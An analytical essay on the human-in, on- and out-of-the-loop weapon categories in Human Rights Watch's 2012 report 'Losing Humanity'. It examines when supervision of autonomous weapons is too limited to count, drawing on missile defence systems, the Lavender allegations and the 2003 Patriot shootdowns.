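# The in-, on- and out-of-the-loop weapon categories in Human Rights Watch's 2012 report "Losing Humanity"

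## The 2012 report and its three categories

*Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* is a report of about 50 pages on weapons that could choose and attack targets without a human. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published it on 19 November 2012. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both institutions and whom Harvard Law School named as lead author, researched and wrote it with two of the clinic's law students, Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck. Steve Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, edited the text. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, reviewed its technical content.

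According to Docherty, no army had a fully autonomous weapon in 2012, though some military and robotics experts expected one within 20 to 30 years. The opening chapter of Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* begins with the American Predator and Reaper drones already flying over Afghanistan, often controlled from the other side of the world, and a Pentagon budget for unmanned systems of roughly $6 billion a year. *Losing Humanity* called on states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone developed them. Such a ban has to distinguish these weapons from the ones armies already own, so the report sorts weapons into three categories by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop".

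In its press release, Human Rights Watch called the report the first major publication on fully autonomous weapons by a nongovernmental organisation. The idea of a ban was older than the report. On the day of release, the international relations blog Duck of Minerva noted that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and that the British group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. Sharkey, the report's technical reviewer, was a founder of the Committee and so had already taken a side in the debate.

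### What the loop is

In an attack, a person or machine finds a possible target, chooses to attack it, attacks, and checks what happened. The sequence then starts over, which is why people call it a loop.

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and measures again, without needing anyone present. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965, which divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and closed-loop systems without one. The third category, with a human "on" the loop, came later.

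In writing about drones, people who argue over whether humans are in, on or out of "the loop" usually mean the four steps that John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, used to describe decisions in a dogfight: observe, orient, decide and act (Marra and McNeil, 2013, *Understanding "the Loop"*). A pilot gathers data through the senses, works out what the data mean, chooses a course of action and carries it out. Engineers have since used the model to describe machines. Its defenders admit that it is a gross oversimplification, since the steps overlap in time and feed back into one another, but Marra and McNeil point out that it lets one compare systems by which steps each can perform.

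Boyd thought the pilot who got round the loop faster and more accurately than his opponent had the advantage. If that is right, requiring a human to approve every shot slows the process, and armed forces have a standing reason to change that human's role. In testimony to a Senate committee in 2020, which DiNapoli quotes, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the head of US Northern Command, asked for a move from the human in the loop to the human on the loop, so that decisions could come "at the speed of relevance".

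### Command and override

In a hypothetical case, a robotic aircraft is patrolling above a road at night when its sensors detect a truck with long tubes on its back. The software classifies the tubes as a rocket launcher, marks the truck as a target and prepares a missile. These steps could be the same in all three categories.

Suppose first that the aircraft is a human-in-the-loop weapon. It sends the picture to an operator and fires its missile only if she decides that the truck is a launcher and gives the command. If she gives no command, because she is unsure or the radio link has dropped, the aircraft does not fire.

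If this were a human-on-the-loop weapon, the operator would see the same picture with a countdown of, say, ten seconds beside it. She could stop the attack if she thought the tubes were irrigation pipes, but if she did nothing, the missile would launch.

A human-out-of-the-loop weapon fires without asking or warning anybody. The operator, if there is one, learns about the truck afterwards.

The first two cases can look alike, with the same woman at the same screen and one button under her hand, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. The in-the-loop aircraft fires only if she commands it to, while the on-the-loop aircraft fires unless she overrides it within ten seconds. If the tubes really are irrigation pipes, the in-the-loop aircraft kills the farmer only if she repeats the software's mistake, whereas the on-the-loop aircraft kills him unless she notices the mistake and acts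 in time. When the software is right, the on-the-loop aircraft has the advantage, because a real launcher may fire its rockets while an in-the-loop operator is still thinking.

### The three definitions

Human Rights Watch defines the three categories on page 2 of the report, in the summary. A human-in-the-loop weapon is a robot that "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both without a command, but an operator oversees it and "can override the robots' actions". A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction".

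"Losing Humanity" adopts an existing division, noting that robotic weapons "are often divided" in this way. Military planners were already using the same terms. The US Air Force's 2009 flight plan for unmanned aircraft, which the report quotes, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than "in" it.

All three definitions describe the same two acts, selecting targets and delivering force, and only the human's part in them changes. The first category is therefore very wide. It takes in a drone whose crew finds the target, studies it and fires, and it also takes in the aircraft above the road, whose software does everything except give the final permission. Sharkey later cut this more finely. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted five levels from research on how people supervise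 machines:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program offers a list of targets and a human chooses among them.
3. The program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. The program selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. The program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

The first three levels fall within the report's in-the-loop category. The shift from human command to human override comes between the third and fourth levels. Sharkey, the report's technical reviewer, later recommended the first level as the ideal, so a weapon can meet the report's definition of in-the-loop and still be two levels short of it.

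"Losing Humanity" defines an on-the-loop weapon as one that an operator "can" override, but does not specify how much time she must have or what she must be able to see. An out-of-the-loop weapon is one "capable" of working without a human, so the category depends on what the machine can do, however its owners choose to run it. A gun that usually waits for a human command but has a setting for firing alone therefore seems to count as in-the-loop when it is waiting for commands and as out-of-the-loop all the time.

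DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects to the terms more broadly and argues that the Pentagon should stop using them, though he still cites the report's three definitions more than thirteen years after publication. One of his reasons is that whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but a driver who watches is on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. The same problem arises with weapons. The US Air Force wants a pilot in a crewed fighter to call plays, as in American football, for uncrewed aircraft flying alongside, and DiNapoli asks whether calling the play puts the pilot in the loop. He notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general,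 would count a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

This objection is stronger against casual talk about the loop than against the report's definitions. Docherty and her co-authors name the two acts that matter, so ordering the patrol over the road does not by itself put the officer in the loop, just as writing the software does not put the engineer there. But "select" is still ambiguous. If the officer ordered the destruction of any rocket launcher on that road, then the officer has selected a kind of target and the software has selected this truck, and the definitions do not settle which choice counts.

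### Robots and autonomy

"Losing Humanity" uses "robot" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. Based on an interview with Sharkey, it describes robots as machines that can sense and act according to their programming. Other writers add "think", but Human Rights Watch explains in a footnote that this means only processing "if…, then…" commands. Robotic weapons are unmanned, and the term covers all three categories, including remote-controlled drones. A Predator whose crew decides on every shot is a robot in this sense, but Human Rights Watch did not propose to ban such weapons.

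Autonomy is "the ability of a machine to operate without human supervision", and it comes in degrees. Human Rights Watch explains that at the low end it may be only a drone's ability to fly home when something breaks. A weapon can therefore be highly autonomous in flight and have no autonomy in the use of force. The three categories concern only the selecting and attacking of targets, so an aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still a human-in-the-loop weapon if it cannot fire without a command.

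### The law behind the categories

The operator above the road is supposed to contribute judgment, much of it legal. International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former, so someone has to judge whether the tubes are a launcher or pipes. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so even a real launcher may be off limits if it is parked outside a full hospital. Military necessity allows only the force needed to achieve a legitimate military aim, and it does not excuse breaches of the other rules.

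"Losing Humanity" argues that a machine could not apply these rules, because applying them often takes human judgment. Its example is telling a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy, which a soldier does by understanding what the person intends. On this view, the categories differ in who makes that judgment. An in-the-loop weapon needs a human command, so a human makes the judgment before it attacks. An on-the-loop weapon acts on its own assessment unless a human reaches a different one in time to override it. With an out-of-the-loop weapon, nobody makes the judgment at the moment of attack.

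Two further legal ideas apply to weapons themselves rather than to single attacks. The Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch reads it as prohibiting weapons that run counter to that conscience, and thinks fully autonomous weapons likely would. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new weapon they develop or acquire and determine whether international law would prohibit its use. (The campaign group Article 36 is named after this provision.) "Losing Humanity" calls for these reviews to start at the earliest stage of development and to cover technology that could lead to fully autonomous weapons, even if nobody has yet put it in a weapon.

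### "Fully autonomous weapon"

Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for those that allow a human on the loop but are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited". The report treats "killer robots" and "lethal autonomous robots" as synonyms for the term, but cautions in a footnote that experts do not all mean exactly the same thing by them.

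The dividing line for the ban proposed in "Losing Humanity" therefore falls within the second category, on-the-loop weapons, rather than between two categories. If the operator of the aircraft above the road has ten minutes and a sharp picture, the aircraft is an on-the-loop weapon and falls outside the definition of a fully autonomous weapon. The same aircraft, with the same override button, presumably counts as fully autonomous if the operator has only half a second and a blurred picture.

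## When human supervision is too limited to count

The override button on that aircraft works equally well in both cases, so it takes an argument to move the aircraft from one class to the other. Human Rights Watch gives that argument in pieces: a sentence and a footnote on page 2 of "Losing Humanity", a remark on page 13 and a paragraph on page 46. Together they support what one can call the limited-supervision rule, under which an on-the-loop weapon with too little real supervision counts as fully autonomous. In numbered steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

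1. Human supervision protects civilians from a weapon's mistakes only if the supervisor can stop a wrong attack.
2. Some on-the-loop weapons leave the supervisor no real chance to stop a wrong attack.
3. Civilians are therefore no safer from these weapons than from out-of-the-loop weapons, which have no supervisor.
4. A ban meant to protect civilians should treat equally dangerous weapons alike.
5. These on-the-loop weapons therefore belong in the same class as out-of-the-loop weapons.

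Without such a rule, the ban would be easy to dodge. A manufacturer could add a screen and an override button that nobody could press in time to an out-of-the-loop weapon, and sell it as an on-the-loop weapon.

Step 1 is a little too strong. Suppose the operator has only half a second. She cannot save the farmer with the irrigation pipes, but she can see what happened and ground the aircraft before it reaches the next farm. An unsupervised aircraft with the same fault might go on firing all night. Human Rights Watch could answer that the rule of distinction applies to every attack, including the first. That is true and enough to condemn the first shot, but it does not show that civilians are "no safer" with her there. They are no safer only if the weapon attacks once, or attacks so fast that nobody can learn from the first mistake before the last one.

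### How supervision fails

On page 46, Human Rights Watch mentions a human who has too little time to override. In the road example, the operator has to look at the picture, recognise the pipes, decide and press the button. If that takes her fifteen seconds, a ten-second countdown is too short.

On the same page, "Losing Humanity" mentions a human with too many machines to watch. Suppose each aircraft now gives a minute's warning before it fires, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check a picture. With one aircraft, she has time to spare. If four aircraft find targets in the same minute, she can check only two of them, and the other two fire unchecked.

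On page 13, "Losing Humanity" adds automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. An operator with one aircraft to assess and plenty of time may still allow a launch because the software has been right all month. More time does little to correct this, and a better machine may even make it worse, since someone who has watched 500 correct identifications has little reason to study the next one closely. An operator's trust in the software is also much harder for an inspector to measure than the length of the countdown or the number of aircraft.

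Other writers say supervision is also too limited when the human lacks information. DiNapoli cites a 2014 paper by the campaign group Article 36, which argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, has no meaningful control over the weapon. He also cites Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who thinks a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed human makes it, has enough time to deliberate and is accountable for it. Asaro's conditions apply equally to a human who gives commands and to one who can override the weapon.

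### Page 2 and page 46

"Losing Humanity" words its rule on limited supervision in two ways. On page 2, the report counts out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous and extends the term only to weapons that "allow a human on the loop". The ban on page 46 covers weapons with "such limited human involvement" that humans are effectively out of the loop. This wording does not mention the on-the-loop category, so it could apply to a weapon from any category.

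The difference between the two wordings matters when an operator approves everything. Say the aircraft is again an in-the-loop weapon, which sends its picture and waits. The operator gets sixty requests an hour, glances at each for two seconds and presses "fire" every time. Read literally, the page 2 wording excludes this aircraft from the fully autonomous category because it attacks only on a human command, while the page 46 wording covers it because the operator is barely involved.

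The engineer Thomas Sheridan's older scale of ten levels of autonomy, which Marra and McNeil reproduce, helps to show how much the wordings differ. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then tells the human what it did. Page 2 describes the change from level 6 to level 7 as the time for a veto shrinks towards zero. Page 46 seems to allow a change from level 5 to level 7 as well, when the human's approval is only a formality.

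It is less clear that "Losing Humanity" was meant to count a weapon as fully autonomous when a human approves each target but has no real chance to judge it. Both examples on page 46, too little time and too many machines, concern a human who oversees a weapon rather than one who commands it. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, read "Losing Humanity" as leaving out semi-autonomous systems, which would normally include a weapon that waits for a human to approve each target. He approved of leaving them out because he thought they "differ qualitatively" from fully autonomous ones. However, Human Rights Watch (2014) described fully autonomous weapons as able to select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement", which is much closer to page 46 than to page 2. The numbered argument also applies here, because an operator who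 has no real chance to recognise a wrong target before approving it protects the farmer no better than one who has no real chance to override the weapon.

There is still one good reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently, which is that only the on-the-loop aircraft keeps attacking if its operator falls asleep. An overworked operator of an in-the-loop weapon can also let requests lapse, unless her commander requires a certain number of approvals an hour. Page 46 is probably best read as covering an in-the-loop weapon when working conditions leave the operator no chance to judge. It should not cover a weapon whose operator has ample time but is careless, because a remote-controlled drone would then count as fully autonomous whenever its crew stopped paying attention.

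It is hard to tell a careful operator from one who rubber-stamps the software's targets, because both may approve everything. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, a batch of 100 targets will contain no mistakes about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), so a careful operator would usually approve all 100. To tell them apart, someone would have to slip false targets into the queue and see whether the operator rejects them.

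### What Thurnher wrote

Human Rights Watch supports its wording on page 2 with a footnote to Thurnher (2012), a US Army lawyer who taught at the Naval War College and was in favour of the weapons. In *No One at the Controls*, he argued that the laws of war would permit what he called lethal autonomous robots in most circumstances. Human Rights Watch credits him with recognising that an override has to be meaningful, and quotes his remarks that the robots need "some version of a human override" and that oversight does not work if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

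In Thurnher's article, these remarks are five sentences apart and concern different controls. His override lets a commander shut the robot down or call it back at once. The "rubber stamp" remark is about a robot that has stopped for human permission. Thurnher wanted commanders to set limits in advance, for example on how much civilian harm a mission may cause. If an attack was likely to exceed a limit, the robot would have to consult a human first. That human would need a very clear picture of the robot's situation, and the consultation would be pointless if they always agreed.

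When Thurnher's robot requests human approval, it is working as an in-the-loop weapon. The footnote therefore combines a remark about approvals with a remark about overrides to support a sentence about on-the-loop weapons. The misreading is slight, and the rubber-stamp remark fits page 46 better than the page it appears on. Human Rights Watch can fairly cite Thurnher for the general point that a human who supervises only as a formality provides no effective oversight, and the point carries more weight coming from a supporter of the weapons. But he did not say that an override must leave time to stop each attack, and the brake he described does not require anyone to watch each shot.

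Thurnher also did not concede that a robot without these controls would be unlawful. He recommended them to "prudent" commanders as additional measures for weapons he already thought mostly lawful. He did not accept that civilians depend on a supervisor at the moment of attack, because in his scheme a human does much of the protecting beforehand. Commanders program the robot to attack only certain targets or types of target. They send it where there are few civilians, such as underwater or into the demilitarised zone in Korea, and use it mainly against declared enemy forces rather than insurgents who look like civilians. They can also order it to hold fire until someone shoots at it, since a robot doesn't need to protect itself. He admitted that it was unclear whether a robot's own judgment of excessive harm would satisfy the rule of proportionality, but he thought a commander's orders about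 acceptable harm might be enough.

This is the most serious challenge to step 1 of the argument. If the commander had told the aircraft not to fire within a kilometre of any farm, the farmer would have survived even with nobody watching the screen. But limits set beforehand work only if the robot detects when it has reached them. A robot that misidentifies irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher also misidentifies the farmer as a soldier, so it predicts no civilian casualties and does not request permission to fire. Geographical limits avoid this problem because a robot can determine its location without identifying what is in front of it, but they help only where a commander can predict that few civilians will be present.

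Thurnher's override would fail in one of the situations for which he wanted the robots. Among his reasons for wanting them were that crews are expensive, that battles may become too fast for human controllers and that an enemy may jam the radio link. He praised robots for being able to strike after losing contact with their base, but a robot that has lost contact cannot receive the order to return.

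His support for the weapons did not weaken after the report came out. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher called the report a "scathing critique" but credited it with starting an important debate about whether taking humans out of the loop is lawful.

### Where the line falls

Half a second is too little time for the operator above the road, and ten minutes is presumably enough, but times in between, such as ten seconds, are harder to classify. Human Rights Watch sets no minimum time and no maximum number of machines, and on page 46 it leaves the question of where to draw the line to "further study".

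It would be hard to put a number on how long the operator needs, because that depends on the quality of her picture, her experience and what else is on the road. Even an exact figure for one aircraft would not be enough, because her workload also depends on the number of aircraft and the pace of the fighting. Suppose each aircraft finds six possible targets an hour and checking one takes 30 seconds. Each aircraft then needs three minutes of her attention an hour, so she can supervise at most 20, and fewer in practice, since targets do not arrive at even intervals. With 25 aircraft, she would have 75 minutes of checking to do every hour, and some targets would go unchecked. On a quiet night, with one target an hour for each aircraft, she could in theory supervise 120.

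Under the limited-supervision rule, then, the 25 aircraft may be fully autonomous weapons with one operator but not with two, even though their software is the same. This is a problem for a ban that covers development and production as well as use, because an inspector at the factory cannot know how many operators the army will assign or how intense the fighting will be.

One could avoid the problem by looking only at the weapon's design. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compares Human Rights Watch's on-the-loop weapons with the "human-supervised" weapons of a US directive, which are "designed to provide human operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements". The two classes look alike, but an inspector can apply the directive's test using only design drawings. On that wording, however, a weapon with a good override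 button and a hopelessly overworked operator would still seem to count as supervised, although Human Rights Watch wrote its rule to exclude such a weapon.

Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that many standards in the laws of war are not numerical. The rule of proportionality sets no number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive", yet some attacks plainly violate it. Similarly, one can condemn a half-second override without knowing whether ten seconds would be enough. Designers could also build some of the conditions into the weapon, with a countdown that no commander can shorten and software that caps the number of aircraft connected to each operator.

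The comparison with proportionality is a good answer to the charge of vagueness but a weaker one to the objection about staffing. Whoever applies the proportionality test is judging a particular attack and knows its circumstances, while a ban on a kind of weapon has to work before those circumstances exist. Unless designers build the limits into the weapon, the rule is better suited to regulating how an army may use a weapon than which weapons a factory may make.

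### Is the loop the right measure?

Some writers would not sort weapons by the loop at all. DiNapoli makes the most direct objection, which is that the idea sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. An operator who is paying no attention can still be in or on the loop. He draws on a 2023 article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that a human can play in an automated decision. These include correcting the machine's errors, taking the blame, slowing things down, and being what they call a "warm body", whose presence saves a job. If people in all these roles are in the loop, DiNapoli argues, a regulator learns very little from knowing that there is a human in it.

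DiNapoli is right that the bare categories set no standard for the quality of human control. But the limited-supervision rule is an attempt to supply one, and DiNapoli himself cites "Losing Humanity" for the view that some humans who are officially on the loop are really out of it. He would replace the loop categories with meaningful human control. That would make quality the main concern, as it probably should be, but someone would still have to decide how much control is meaningful, and Human Rights Watch left that question to further study.

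Marra and McNeil thought talk of the loop too imprecise even before the report came out; a first version of their paper dates from May 2012. They prefer to measure a machine's autonomy by how often it needs an operator, how well it handles unfamiliar surroundings and how freely it can change its plan to complete a mission. Considering the surroundings is a real improvement, because ten seconds of warning may be plenty over an empty sea and far too little above a road that farmers use, and the three loop categories do not distinguish these cases. Counting interactions is less helpful for judging supervision. An operator who approves sixty requests an hour with little scrutiny interacts with her aircraft constantly, so by that measure it is less autonomous than one whose operator studies a single request for an hour.

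Three years after the report, Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, objected that nobody had offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons for the law of armed conflict. As a result, she wrote, people often confused legal, ethical, policy and political arguments. Her own definition is based on the machine's ability to act on conclusions it derives from the information it gathers. Such a definition has the advantage of classifying a weapon the same way however many operators supervise it. However, it cannot distinguish a well-supervised weapon from a badly supervised one if the machines are the same, so a regulator concerned with the quality of supervision would need a separate rule.

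Another criticism is that the loop directs attention to one person at one moment. DiNapoli, citing the military artificial intelligence researcher Merel Ekelhof, argues that military decisions are spread across many people and machines. His example of what the loop misses is the 2017 collision between the American destroyer John S. McCain and an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, and the developers of the ship's new touch-screen steering system faced no known consequences. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Control of the steering had passed from one station to another without the crew realising, and they did not recover it in time.

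This criticism shows that supervision at the last moment is not enough, but it still matters whether anyone can stop a weapon at that point, since even one that hundreds of careful people designed and tested will sometimes mark the wrong truck. If anything, the McCain collision supports the limited-supervision rule, because the ship had a full crew at the controls who could not steer it for several crucial minutes.

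### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known recent allegation of nominal approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. According to Abraham, the main check was that the target was a man, though the army knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten.

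If that account is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target is male will catch a woman the program listed by mistake, but it will miss every man listed by mistake, even if the officer spends two minutes on it.

The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily establish how typical the 20 seconds were.

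In September 2024, Human Rights Watch published an analysis of four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender. It warned that the tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them to choose targets might increase harm to civilians and lead to violations of the laws of war. Many of these problems arise before an officer sees a name, so more time would help the officer only if she could use it to find evidence that did not come from the same data.

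Lavender does not fit the 2012 report's categories. As Abraham describes it, the program recommends people to attack but does not carry out the attacks, so it is not a robot that both selects targets and delivers force. The page 2 wording does not cover it, because there is no on-the-loop weapon. The page 46 wording covers "weapons", and could apply only if the program, the officer and the aircraft that drops the bomb counted as a single weapon. But the reasoning behind the limited-supervision rule applies fully to the alleged practice, because an officer who has no real chance to spot a wrong name does not protect the person wrongly named.

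## Missile defences that leave seconds to intervene

The weapons in service in 2012 that came closest to a half-second override were guns and missiles for shooting down other munitions. Human Rights Watch calls them automatic weapons defense systems and describes four on pages 9 to 13 of "Losing Humanity": the American Phalanx and C-RAM, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis. According to the report, a person has at most a few seconds to approve or stop the response that the computer has worked out, and in some cases may have no part in it. That description covers all three categories, since it allows for a human command, a human override or no human involvement.

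### From detection to firing

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20mm gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. Its radar searches for approaching objects, and its computer identifies which ones threaten the ship. The system then tracks one and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at it. The radar follows both the bullets and the missile, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The system then checks whether it has destroyed the target. Human Rights Watch quotes the Navy's claim that no other deployed close-in weapon performs all these steps autonomously. A sailor has to switch on the autonomous mode but has no part in the individual shot, so on this description the Phalanx is an out-of-the-loop weapon.

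C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar) is a land version of the Phalanx that the United States first sent to its bases in Iraq in 2005. The radar detects a shell or rocket in flight and the computer predicts its path. Then, according to an Army publication that Human Rights Watch cites, "a human operator certifies the target", and the gun fires. If the gun cannot fire without that certification, C-RAM is an in-the-loop weapon. But Human Rights Watch also quotes P. W. Singer, whose book *Wired for War* is about military robots. Singer wrote that the operator has only a veto and half a second in which to use it, which would make C-RAM an on-the-loop weapon. The two accounts disagree about whether the gun fires if the operator does nothing, and Human Rights Watch does not settle which is right.

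Iron Dome fires interceptor missiles at rockets and artillery shells launched from up to 70 kilometres away. Its radar detects the incoming threat, and a split second later the computer sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. Iron Dome is an in-the-loop weapon because it fires only on that command, even though the operator has so little time to decide.

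Germany designed Mantis, a set of six 35mm guns, to protect its bases in Afghanistan. Sensors detect and track an incoming projectile, and the guns engage it automatically. The operator "only has to monitor" the process. Human Rights Watch could not tell from its sources whether the operator could also override it. If so, Mantis is an on-the-loop weapon. Otherwise, it is out of the loop.

The category can also depend on who owns the weapon. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, quotes a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a human has to authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx. If a British sailor approves each burst, the Royal Navy's Phalanx is an in-the-loop weapon. If the sailor only authorises the automatic mode when a threat is near, the gun then selects its own targets. The minister did not specify which he meant.

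### What fits into 4.5 seconds

According to Human Rights Watch, Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. A rocket flying straight at the base from that distance at a steady 300 metres per second would arrive in ten seconds. If the guns took the full 4.5 seconds to fire, the rocket would have flown 1,350 metres and have 1,650 left. Shells averaging 1,000 metres per second would meet it about 1.3 seconds later, some 1.3 kilometres from the base.

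The army could delay firing to give the operator longer to intervene. Suppose it wants to destroy the rocket at least 500 metres from the base. The rocket reaches that point 8.3 seconds after detection and the shells need half a second to cover 500 metres, so the guns have to fire by 7.8 seconds. The operator gains 3.3 seconds, but the guns then have little or no time for a second burst if the first misses. With a rocket twice as fast, the operator gains no time, because the rocket is already only 300 metres from the base when the guns are ready.

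Singer's half-second veto is a ninth of the 4.5 seconds, and the slower rocket covers 150 metres in that half-second. A person waiting to press a button when a light comes on needs roughly a quarter of a second to react. Half a second is long enough to respond to a signal like that, but hardly long enough to look at a radar track, doubt it and decide to stop the gun. Even the full 4.5 seconds is less than a third of the time the operator above the road needed to recognise irrigation pipes.

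Mantis is not unusually fast. Bode and Watts found reports that several other close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, respond in about six seconds. The longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. These numbers come from open sources such as manufacturers' brochures, and they measure how quickly a system can act in automatic mode. A crew that picks up a slow target at long range may have much longer.

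### Why Human Rights Watch calls them automatic

Human Rights Watch concludes that all four systems "fall short of being fully autonomous" and are better described as automatic, even though a gun whose operator has half a second to stop it seems to fall under the limited-supervision rule. It takes the distinction from Sharkey, who defines an automatic robot as one that carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, such as a robot arm painting a car. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in an open, unstructured environment and uses its sensors to adjust its movements. Human Rights Watch adds that the defence systems seem less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary, defensive and meant to destroy munitions.

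Sharkey's distinction does not fit the Phalanx very well. In a paint shop, the car arrives in the same place every time, but a missile can come from any direction, in any weather, with friendly helicopters nearby. The Phalanx also uses its radar to correct its aim while it fires, much as Sharkey's autonomous robot uses its sensors. A close-in gun still works in a fairly simple environment, since few things other than weapons fly straight at a warship at several hundred metres per second. But that simplicity depends on the target's speed and path, and is lost when the target is slower.

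"Losing Humanity" also has an internal difficulty. Its general definition of autonomy concerns only human supervision, and by that measure a Phalanx in automatic mode is highly autonomous. Human Rights Watch concedes that the defence systems have "a significant degree of autonomy". Sharkey's distinction instead depends on how orderly the machine's surroundings are. The loop categories include remote-controlled drones as in-the-loop weapons, although their crews make every decision to fire. It would therefore be strange to exclude the Phalanx, which can fire by itself, on the grounds that the categories cover only robots that are autonomous in Sharkey's sense.

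The other three features, being stationary, defensive and aimed at munitions, apply unevenly. A Phalanx is bolted to the deck but moves with the ship. Human Rights Watch notes that the gun can also engage aircraft and that later models can engage helicopters and small gunboats, all of which may have people aboard. Bode and Watts add that the exporter of a Russian naval gun, the AK-630M-2, advertises it for use against "open enemy manpower" on the shore. Mantis and Iron Dome fit the description of weapons aimed at munitions much better. A weapon can be stationary and defensive and still target people, as a gun that shot everyone who approached a fence would.

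### A better case for the exemption

The limited-supervision rule is based on the idea that a supervisor protects civilians from the weapon's mistakes. A human veto protects fewer people from Mantis than from the aircraft above the road. If the aircraft mistakes irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher, a farmer dies, but if Mantis mistakes a large bird for a mortar shell, the army only wastes some ammunition. Hesitating also endangers more people at the base, because a real shell may land on a barracks while the operator is still checking.

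Much of the legal judgment is also easier to make in advance, because the target is a mortar shell rather than a person who might be a civilian. An officer can set the gun to fire only at small objects on a shell's path, close to the base and away from air routes, and those limits still hold when nobody has time to intervene. This is Thurnher's point about limits set before a mission, and it works better here than above the road because a radar can measure speed and trajectory without interpreting what anyone on the ground is doing.

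The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition seeking a ban, defended the exemption in 2020. According to Bode and Watts, it argued that systems such as Iron Dome and the Phalanx work within tight parameters in fairly controlled environments, target munitions rather than people, and offer a chance to override them. It concluded that they seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. The first two reasons are good ones for a gun with the settings just described, but the chance to override it adds little if it lasts half a second.

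This argument implies that a weapon can be out of the loop and still be tolerable, which makes the loop categories a weaker guide to which weapons are acceptable. It also applies only to using a weapon against particular targets in a particular place, not to every weapon called a missile defence. A gun beside a town is harder to justify even if it never misidentifies anything because, as Human Rights Watch points out, fragments from a successful interception can injure civilians below. The whole argument also depends on the software's ability to distinguish a munition from an aircraft.

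### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American long-range air defence system that entered service in the 1980s, can engage aircraft as well as missiles. In semi-automatic mode, according to Bode and Watts, the operators make all the critical firing decisions. In automatic mode, once the operators have put the system into "ready" status, it can fire without further human action, and they have only a few seconds to veto the shot.

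During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot responded by attacking the battery. Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the campaign were against friendly aircraft.

The software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired. The British inquiry found that the contributing causes included the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the crew's firing doctrine and training, the fact that the battery was working on its own, and the state of the Tornado's identification equipment.

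Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes on autonomous weapons, says that in the F-18 case the battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused them to fire. In the 2012 report's terms, the officer may have understood the order as a preparation, but then had only seconds to override the weapon and prevent a launch.

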